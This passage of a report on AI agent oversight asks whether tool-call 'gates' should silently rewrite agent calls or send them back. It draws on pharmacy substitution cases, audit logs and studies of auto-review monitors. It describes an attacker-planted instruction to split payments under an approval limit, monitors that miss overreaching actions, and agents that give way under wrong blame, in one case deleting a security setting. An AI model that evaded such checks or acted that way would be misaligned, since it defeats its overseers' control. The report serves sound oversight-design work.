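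### Substituting something else

Pharmacists can also get into trouble for solving a problem with a prescription themselves. In August 2025 a committee of the General Pharmaceutical Council, the British regulator, heard the case of a Cheshire pharmacist who had supplied generic medicines when doctors had prescribed particular brands. He said he had struggled to obtain the prescribed products. P3 Pharmacy's *Pharmacist who dispensed generic POMs against branded scripts warned by GPhC* reports that he also supplied halved 1 mg tablets of lorazepam, a sedative, to make up a prescribed dose of 500 micrograms.

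The committee found that the substitutions had harmed nobody, but it still gave the pharmacist a warning because he had knowingly broken the rules. The warning stays on the public register for 12 months. Bowcott also reports in *Pharmacist warned for dispensing generics amid 'lack of supply'* that the committee had no concerns about his current fitness to practise. The planned change in UK law wouldn't permit most of these substitutions either.

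The pharmacist also admitted labelling medicines to match what he had dispensed, not what the doctor had prescribed, though he denied being dishonest. A patient's allergic reaction to a patch from the pharmacy prompted two health service staff to investigate. They compared the doctors' records with the care homes' charts and the medicines themselves, and on their first visits found at least 31 substitutions affecting 27 patients. The doctor's record showed the brand, while the label correctly described the contents of the box, so neither looked wrong on its own.

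A silent rewrite can leave one call in the agent's conversation and a different one in the tool's log, so an investigator has to compare the two to discover that the agent didn't write the call that ran.

The Cheshire pharmacist was at least trying to supply equivalent medicines. *Unauthorized drug substitution not acceptable* (Alberta College of Pharmacy, 2020) describes a much worse case, in which a pharmacist knowingly gave a patient the steroid prednisone instead of Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction.

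None of these cases shows how a court would divide liability if a pharmacist secretly amended a prescription and the patient came to harm. The prescriber would have a good argument that someone else chose the treatment, but might still be partly liable if the original order was faulty. The doctor in the Amoxil case was partly liable for the effects of a drug he had never prescribed.

### Records and the people who rely on them

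The Horton case also shows that old records can be important evidence. Her doctor claimed that she had told him she took 4 mg a day. Five years after the events, the pharmacy disclosed two pages from its prescription book, which showed that the same doctor had prescribed the correct 0.5 mg tablets only a month before the mistake. The High Court of Justice said this completely undermined his account. The book contained no note of a query about the later prescription, and the judge took this as evidence that nobody had queried it.

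The label on the bottle led to further harm. British pharmacies couldn't get 4 mg tablets, so the pharmacist substituted 2 mg tablets and doubled the number. He had only 55 of the 56 he needed. The prescription didn't say how many to take, so the label told Horton to follow her doctor's directions. She didn't read it and took one a day as usual, which gave her four times her normal dose.

While visiting the United States, she showed the bottle to another doctor and asked for more. She probably told him it was a four-week supply. Fifty-five tablets of 2 mg over 28 days come to about 4 mg a day, so he prescribed 4 mg tablets. She took one a day, eight times her normal dose, and became seriously ill. The judge held the pharmacy responsible for this too, because a pharmacist should expect other doctors to rely on a label.

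The label accurately described the tablets but didn't mention that they replaced a different strength, or that the pharmacist had noticed a sudden increase and hadn't checked it. An agent's record can mislead a later reader in the same way after a silent rewrite. For example, a second agent that takes over the backup job may plan its work around files it wrongly thinks are gone.

People who intend to keep records may not record everything where others will look. *Analysis of Clinical Intervention Documentation by Dispensing Pharmacists in a Teaching Hospital* (Davydov, Caliendo and colleagues, 2003) covers two months in two units at Mount Sinai Hospital. When pharmacists there contacted a prescriber about a possible error, they noted the contact on the original order. The hospital also encouraged them to report these contacts as interventions, which went into a database.

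The 14 pharmacists had to contact prescribers about 221 orders but documented only 109 (49.3%) as interventions. Hospital policy meant the other contacts should still have appeared on the orders, but anyone who searched the database for repeated mistakes would have missed about half of them. Because these were queries, at least one other person knew about each. If a pharmacist silently amends an order and forgets to record the change, perhaps nobody else will know about it.

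A gate can write its log automatically, so the record doesn't depend on busy staff filling in a form. Its developers still have to decide what to record and who can read the log.

### Who could be responsible for an edited call?

A gate can't lose a licence or pay compensation, so responsibility has to fall on people or organisations. The main candidates are the user who set the task, the organisation that deployed the agent, the developer of the model, and whoever wrote the gate's rules. One company may fill several of these roles, or it may buy the gate from an outside supplier. A human reviewer who edits the call on an approval screen is also a candidate.

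Suppose the operator clearly asked the agent to delete backups older than 90 days. The agent wrote 3, the gate silently changed it to 30, and the tool deleted 60 backups that the operator wanted to keep. Each of the four might have something to answer for:

- The user may have done nothing wrong, though an ambiguous instruction would have made the agent's mistake easier to understand.
- The deploying organisation chose to give this agent access to the backups, adopted the rule, and let the gate make the change without telling anyone.
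- The model developer produced a model that misread a clear instruction, but may have warned customers that such mistakes happen.
- The rule's author decided that 30 should replace every lower number, without giving the gate a way to find out what the operator wanted.

The pharmacy cases suggest that the agent's error would still matter even if the gate made a second one. They also suggest that the people behind a gate couldn't simply blame the agent if the gate detected a suspicious value and let it through. But these cases are only analogies, because the courts judged trained pharmacists by the standards of their profession, while whoever writes a gate's rules may owe duties under a contract or other areas of law.

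A silent rewrite could also lead the operator to blame the wrong party. When the operator finds that a 45-day-old backup is missing, the conversation will show that the agent asked to delete everything older than 3 days. The obvious conclusion is that the agent's call destroyed the file. The only clue that the gate changed the call might be that the 10-day-old backups are still there.

### What should the log contain?

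To reconstruct an edited call, an investigator needs to know what the agent asked for, what ran, why the gate changed it, when this happened, and who knew. Here is what a log might hold for the backup call:

| Information | Example entry | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Original call | `delete_files(older_than_days=3)` | What the agent got wrong |
| Executed call | `delete_files(older_than_days=30)` | What the gate changed |
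| Rule | "Raise backup limits below 30 to 30", version 4, approved by the head of IT | Who chose the replacement value |
| Times | Edited at 14:02:07, ran at 14:02:08 | Whether any approval or notice came before the action |
| Approval | None | Whether a person agreed to the version that ran |
| Notice | Agent not told; user not told | Whether the rewrite was silent |

The rule's version matters because somebody may change the rule before the investigation starts. If the action was checked under version 4, but the current version 5 sends doubtful limits back to the agent, an investigator who read only version 5 would explain the action wrongly.

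A complete log doesn't make a silent rewrite a disclosed one if only the security team can read it.

Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the log since. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a gate with a tamper-evident record. It uses *hashes*, short fingerprints that a program calculates from data. Even a tiny change to the data produces a different fingerprint. The hash of each record depends on the record's contents and on the previous hash:

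hₙ = SHA-256(dₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

Here dₙ is the content of record *n*, hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous record, ‖ means joining the two, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Suppose record 40 holds the agent's original call, and someone later changes the 3 to 30 to hide the mistake. The hash of record 40 and every hash after it no longer match. AEGIS also signs each record with that agent's secret key, so an outsider can't recalculate the hashes and pass off the result as genuine.

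This protects a record after the software has written it, but can't show that the record was complete. If a gate logs only the 30, the chain will preserve a record without the 3. An insider who controls both the log and the keys might also be able to rebuild the whole chain, unless someone keeps a copy of a recent hash elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues tested how well AEGIS blocks attacks, how often it flags harmless calls and how much delay it adds, but they don't report any attempts to tamper with the log.

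AEGIS can allow a call, block it or hold it for a person, but it doesn't edit calls. Each record therefore needs only one version of the call. A gate that rewrites calls would have to record both the original and the rewritten version.

The tests of AEGIS also give a good reason to keep both versions. AEGIS wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, and all six were database queries that joined alternative conditions with "or". A gate that tried to repair such a query by removing a condition could make the database return the wrong records without an error message. Someone trying to explain a strange sales report a month later would need to see the query the agent originally wrote.

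### Does an approval survive an edit?

If a person approves an action and the gate then changes it, the person hasn't approved what runs. Under European payment rules, when a bank asks a customer to confirm a remote payment, the customer must know the amount and the recipient. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of those rules, requires the resulting authentication code to be specific to both, and any change to either makes the code invalid.

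This applies even if the change looks harmless. A customer who agrees to pay a €70 bill hasn't agreed to pay €40 towards it, and a part payment might lead to a late fee. An operator who approves deleting 87 backups may not want to delete only 60 if that would free too little disk space for the job.

The scope of the payment rule has been somewhat unclear. The European Banking Authority (EBA) published a question from someone who understood it to cover changes made during authentication. A gate is safest when it edits the call first and then asks for approval, so that the person sees the final version. Claude Code's hooks can work this way, and LEANGUARD similarly ties a customer's confirmation to the exact arguments.

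AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out a way to apply the same idea to agents that shop. Its designers treat the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the other parties don't rely on its word about what the user approved. If the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The merchant signs a file that contains the details of the order.
2. The agent prepares a *closed mandate*, an authorisation for that specific order. It contains a hash of the merchant's file.
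3. The user sees the order in software that doesn't use a language model to communicate or make decisions, and signs the mandate.
4. The merchant checks that the hash matches the order. If it doesn't, the merchant returns an error and the purchase stops.

Suppose the user approves 12 ink cartridges for €180, and a gate with a €150 spending limit then reduces the order to 10. The new order has a different hash, so the user's signature no longer covers it. The agent has to get a new file from the merchant and ask the user to sign again, so the rewrite effectively becomes a query.

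In AP2, the user can also sign an *open mandate*, which captures their constraints and goals before the agent settles on a particular order. For example, the user might allow up to 12 cartridges for no more than €180. The agent can then choose 10 and sign that order with its own key, and the merchant checks that the order fits the limits. This standing permission belongs to the agent. If a gate changed the order after the agent had signed it, the signature would still fail to match the order. A gate with a copy of the agent's key could sign the new version, but the record would then falsely show that the agent had approved it.

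An order within the limits can still be useless, for example if the user needs one cartridge for each of 12 printers.

In a dispute, the signed mandates and receipts are evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. AP2 leaves others to decide how to resolve disputes and how long to keep this evidence. The mandates also don't record why a gate rejected or altered an earlier version of the order, so the organisation running the gate would need its own log.

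### When do the EU's rules apply?

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include record-keeping and human oversight, but they don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act before then. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

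The requirements will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk AI built into other products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The stand-alone category covers uses listed in an annex to the Act. It could include an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not one that deletes old backups.

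The Act assigns duties to roles such as the provider, which puts an AI system on the market or into service, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that writes rules for its own gate may already be a deployer. An outside supplier that sells only the gate is harder to classify, and its role may depend on whether the gate itself counts as an AI system.

Organisations can also meet a general duty to keep logs in different ways. One might record only that `delete_files` ran at 14:02 with a limit of 30, while another might also record the agent's original limit of 3 and the rule that changed it. Both would have an automatic record of the deletion, but only the second could show that the gate had changed the agent's call. A human supervisor could also miss the change if their screen shows the agent's conversation instead of the executed calls. A supervisor who saw the 3 might stop the agent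 and start restoring 27 backups that the gate had already saved from deletion.

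## Which changes could a gate make by itself, and which should it send back?

A gate could reasonably correct a call by itself if only one correction is plausible, the effect is easy to undo, the gate has the information it needs, and someone with authority has approved that kind of edit in advance. It should send most other doubtful calls back to the agent, or to a person if the agent is unlikely to know the answer. This rule comes from this report's own reasoning, and nobody has tested it on a working gate.

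### Is a rewrite cheaper than a question?

Suppose a gate has found a correction it could make. Let *p* be the probability that the operator would want the corrected action, and *L* the loss if they wouldn't. The average loss from rewriting is then (1 − p) × L.

Asking costs *c*, which covers the extra step, the wait and the attention of whoever answers. A question can also fail. The agent might send another wrong call that the gate allows, or abandon a job it should have finished. Let *q* be the probability of failure and *F* the resulting loss. The gate should rewrite only if

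(1 − p) × L < c + q × F.

If a failed question does as much damage as a wrong rewrite, then F = L, and dividing by L gives

1 − p < q + c/L.

When the stakes are high, c/L is close to zero, so the burden of asking hardly matters. The choice then depends on whether the gate's guess or the answer to its question is wrong more often.

Research on when AI assistants should ask their users makes similar comparisons. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that asks only if the net value of asking exceeds the value of acting immediately. *CAPTURE* (2026) gives each question a penalty, which is a fixed amount plus the chance of a wrong answer. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests an assistant that weighs the expected benefit of a question against the burden on the user. In four kinds of task, including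 flight booking and medical diagnosis, it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives. In these studies, though, the uncertainty was about what a user wanted, whereas at a gate it is about a call that an agent has already written.

### Three cases with invented numbers

The figures below are made up to show how the rule works. A question to the agent costs $0.02 and a question to a person costs $5. People answer wrongly 0.5% of the time.

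An agent requests a sales report for 12/31/2026 from a tool that expects the year first. There is no 31st month, so the gate can rewrite the date as 2026-12-31 with 99.99% confidence. But 03/04/2026 could mean 4 March or 3 April, and a gate that assumes the American order might be right 70% of the time. A report for the wrong day costs $10 to redo. If the gate asks the agent instead, the agent still gets the date wrong 1% of the time.

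An agent asks to delete backups older than 3 days, and the gate could change the 3 to 30. There is an 80% chance that the operator would accept 30. If the operator wanted 90, deleting the backups between 30 and 90 days old costs $2,000. If the gate asks the agent instead, 5% of the agent's new calls cause the same loss.

**A payment to a different account.** The agent tries to pay an $8,000 invoice to a bank account mentioned in an email, but the company's records list another account for that supplier. The gate could substitute the account on file. This is right 90% of the time, because the email is probably fraudulent or mistaken. If the supplier really has changed banks, the company loses $4,000 after recovering what it can. If the gate asks the agent, there is a 10% chance that the agent insists on the fraudulent account and the gate allows the payment, which loses the full $8,000. Checking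 costs $20 because a person has to phone the supplier.

| Call | Rewrite | Ask the agent | Ask a person | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date, 12/31/2026 | $0.001 | $0.12 | $5.05 | Rewrite |
| Date, 03/04/2026 | $3.00 | $0.12 | $5.05 | Ask the agent |
| Backups, deleted permanently | $400 | $100.02 | $15 | Ask a person |
| Backups, recoverable for a week | $4 | $1.02 | $5.10 | Ask the agent |
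| Payment | $400 | $800.02 | $60 | Ask a person |

Both date corrections look like the same kind of edit, so a standing permission to "put the year first" would be too broad. The gate also has to check that the date can be read only one way.

The fourth row assumes that deleted backups go to a recycle bin for a week, which cuts the loss from a mistake to $20. The agent's answer is then good enough, so there is no need to interrupt the operator. Making a tool's effects reversible may therefore prevent more interruptions than improving the gate's guesses.

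In the payment case, asking the agent is the worst option because the agent got its information from the suspicious email. A gate could refuse to accept the agent's word about any unlisted account. That would prevent the fraud, but a genuine invoice would stay unpaid until a person stepped in.

These results depend on the guesses. With the other figures unchanged, rewriting the backup call would beat asking a person if the gate were right more than 99.25% of the time. A gate that is 99% sure should therefore correct a date but not delete the backups. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes more generally that a fixed probability threshold isn't guaranteed to give the best decisions.

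### How could a gate earn permission to rewrite?

A developer could estimate *p* by having the gate ask the operator before letting it make changes itself. Each time the gate holds a call, it could record the correction it would have made, without showing it to anyone, and ask the operator an open question. If about 400 answers in a row match the hidden corrections, the developer can be 95% confident that the gate's error rate is below 3/400, or 0.75%, which is just low enough for the gate to make the backup decision itself. The Princeton hospital chose its standing permissions similarly, basing them partly on changes that doctors already agreed to over the phone.

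The gate should hide its correction during this trial because people and agents may accept whatever it suggests. The estimate also depends on later calls resembling the earlier ones, so a new agent model or a new customer with different habits could make it useless.

Even when a correction is almost always right, a gate should make it only if someone has approved that kind of correction in advance. That way, a known person has considered the exceptions and can answer for the rule. Filling in a setting the agent left blank is a good candidate. Sample code from GitHub gives shell commands a 30-second time limit only if the agent hasn't set one, so it can't override a deliberate choice. The limit could still stop a program that needs two minutes, and an agent that doesn't know about the limit may look for a fault in the program.

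If a gate makes a change by itself, the effect should be reversible even after the agent has carried on working. In an example from Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, a hook redirects newly written files to a `/sandbox` folder. The original file stays intact, so undoing the change is easy. But the hook redirects only the tool that writes whole files, so if the agent later reads the file from its original location, it will find the old version or nothing. The tool's result includes the new location, which gives the agent a chance to avoid this mistake.

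The gate also needs the right information, which some designers deliberately withhold. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the program reviewing Claude's actions receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or tool results. This prevents Claude from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision, and keeps out most text planted by an attacker.

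A reviewer needs more information to correct an action than to block it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. The reviewer can block the cancellation because the user never named that job. To correct it, the reviewer would have to know which job the user meant.

Reviewers can also recognise a danger but be wrong about what the user has agreed to. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, Anthropic's reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Accuracy also varies with the task. Zheng and colleagues report that their guard model correctly classified 95.7% of tool calls in one test set and 73.8% in another. Choosing the right replacement for a call would usually be harder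 than deciding whether the call is safe.

### Why not ask a person every time?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Its earlier account of auto mode put the figure at 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. None of their own files were at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest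 in showing that its product works.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, perhaps because plans are easier to judge than single commands and users see fewer of them. A gate that escalates the backup call could make it easier to judge by writing "This would delete 27 backups that policy protects" above the command.

Developers have mostly responded to approval fatigue by having software review the actions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans from 14 August 2026. When auto mode's reviewer blocks an action, Claude is told why and instructed to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

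OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Codex reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it checks, and that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions, 720 need a review and the reviewer denies seven. The agent finds a safer route after four denials and asks the user after the other three. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the reviewer at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption.

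All three systems return a blocked action to the agent with an explanation, and none of these accounts describes a reviewer that edits the call. The companies now ask people fewer questions by sending questions to agents instead, which suggests that silent rewriting isn't the only remedy for approval fatigue.

Some questions still have to reach a person, who may be supervising several agents. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled this situation with separate costs for notifying the person, answering and waiting. They found that an agent can't tell from its own task alone which question should come first, because the order depends on everything else in the queue. In tests on 864 simulated sets of tasks, a policy that took the other tasks into account had an average cost 18–31% lower than three common rules for when to ask.

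Their agents can also keep looking for an answer and withdraw the question if they find it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operator's notes give the right backup limit, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance. After one or two failures, asking the operator will often be better than searching again.

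### Where the pharmacy comparison breaks down

The harm from delay in the Philadelphia trial is more relevant to escalating to a human operator, who may be asleep or in a meeting, than to querying an agent, which can answer in seconds.

A gate applies the same rule to every agent behind it, so a bad rule can spread further than one pharmacist's bad habit. If a rule edits 20,000 calls a day and one edit in a thousand is wrong, it spoils 20 calls a day until somebody notices. The errors may also happen together, which a developer who estimates *L* from a single mistake would miss. For example, deleting one server's backups does little harm if another server has copies, but the same rule could delete those copies too. On the other hand, correcting the rule fixes it for every agent at once, while a hospital has to retrain its pharmacists one by one.

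Unlike a ward pharmacist, a gate also has no professional licence to lose, and it often has less context than a pharmacist with the patient's chart. How much context it has depends partly on its design. Cursor's reviewer can open the file that a command would run, and Codex's reviewer can look up missing facts, though according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* it rarely does.

The strongest argument against queries is that an agent may agree with any objection. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents correct work, or had them complete it, and then blamed them for a later failure they hadn't caused. The agents had no access to the evidence that would have cleared them. They should have left the work alone and asked for evidence, but the worst of 14 models damaged it in 60.06% of runs. In one task, the agent recognised that deleting a security setting would take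 a website's encrypted connection offline, and deleted it anyway.

A gate's query arrives before the action runs and usually gives a specific reason, so it should do less harm than these accusations. It could still lead an agent to drop a correct call or undo earlier work. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) also shows that bad feedback can be worse than none. In one comparison, a tool-using agent's answer accuracy was 44.8 with correct search results, 22.3 with no results and 4.7 with results for other questions.

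Agreement from a compliant agent tells the gate very little. Suppose that 80% of a gate's objections are right. One agent accepts 90% of the right objections and 80% of the wrong ones. When it agrees, the chance that the gate was right is

(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 82%,

which is barely higher than before the gate asked. If another agent accepts only 10% of the wrong objections, its agreement raises the chance to 97%.

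*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by having simulated users challenge them, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. Only the GPT-6 models were good at telling right challenges from wrong ones. When the user cited a source that the model couldn't check, five of the seven gave way more readily and four became worse at telling the two apart. A gate that cites an internal policy the agent can't read may have the same effect.

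In a second experiment, however, five of the models never changed a customer's account without the required identity check, even though some of them had readily abandoned correct answers. An agent that gives way in an argument may still follow a firm rule. Basta and colleagues also instructed models to change their answers only on evidence they could verify. This mostly changed how willing the models were to give way overall, and it improved judgement in only one of them.

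The wording of a query may help. An agent asked "Why 3 days, when policy protects backups for 30?" has room to mention an exemption or a request for three months, while one told "3 is wrong, use 30" may just copy the number. Doctors had a similar problem when they followed a pharmacist's query without knowing why a colleague had written the order.

### When should the gate keep its reasons from the agent?

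Whoever chooses the correction, the developer has to decide what to tell the agent. An explanation is most useful after an honest mistake, or when the agent has gone further than the user wanted. It is riskier if the agent is following instructions that an attacker planted in a web page. Suppose the gate explains that payments above $500 need approval. The attacker could have instructed the agent to read any refusal and split the payment into amounts small enough to avoid approval.

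A silent rewrite is a poor response to this danger because it leaves a hijacked agent running, and the agent's next call may get past the gate. Stopping the run and alerting a person is safer. If an attack is possible but not certain, the gate can tell the agent that it blocked the action without revealing the limit. Anthropic and OpenAI both return reasons to the agent, even though their reviewers are meant to catch planted instructions, and they limit repeated attempts. OpenAI's Codex ends its current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, and OpenAI also tells the agent not to seek the same outcome through a workaround.

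Anthropic lists adding credentials, such as passwords, to a call as one use for hooks. Keeping a password out of the agent's record is sensible because the agent might repeat it elsewhere. But the gate can still disclose that it added a login, so the agent knows why the call worked.

A suspected attack is a reason to limit what the agent learns, but not to hide a change from the people responsible for the agent, because the gate can send them a separate message. In Claude Code, for example, a hook can send one message to the user and a separate reason to Claude. Claude might learn only that the hook blocked the payment, while the user learns the destination account and which email mentioned it. If nobody is watching the session, the operator can receive an alert.

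### Why not rewrite more, or always ask?

The best argument for more rewriting is that a query relies on the model that just made the mistake to correct it. In the LEANGUARD experiment, the smallest models made most of the mistakes that an automatic edit might fix. For a company that runs a small, cheap model on millions of routine calls, automatic corrections could prevent many failed attempts.

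A suggested correction may not help such an agent much either. If the agent accepts every suggestion, it will be wrong as often as the gate, so *q* equals 1 − *p*. When the losses are also equal, asking adds to the total loss without preventing any mistakes.

But editing couldn't have fixed most of the calls that LEANGUARD blocked, and Sankar and colleagues haven't yet tried their repairs on a running agent. If an agent tends to go along with whatever the gate suggests, that is also a reason for the gate to ask an open question or to ask someone else. A gate could tell the agent about its edits and still keep all the savings.

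The best argument for always querying is that false alarms do little harm. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, or roughly 40 calls. Anthropic says Claude has to retry once after such an error and then usually finds another way. A gate that rewrote those calls would have changed correct actions, possibly without anyone noticing. Querying also keeps the agent's record accurate, and the developer doesn't have to maintain a list of permitted edits.

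However, each query gives a compliant agent another chance to abandon correct work. Frequent queries can also stop a job. If a gate queried date formats, counted each query as a denial, and ended a run after three denials in a row, three harmless formatting errors could leave an overnight job unfinished. *Proactive Service Agents* points out that a question has no information value if the answer can't change what happens next. The date 12/31/2026 has only one possible meaning, so the gate can rewrite it with the year first, note the change in the agent's record, and let the report run.
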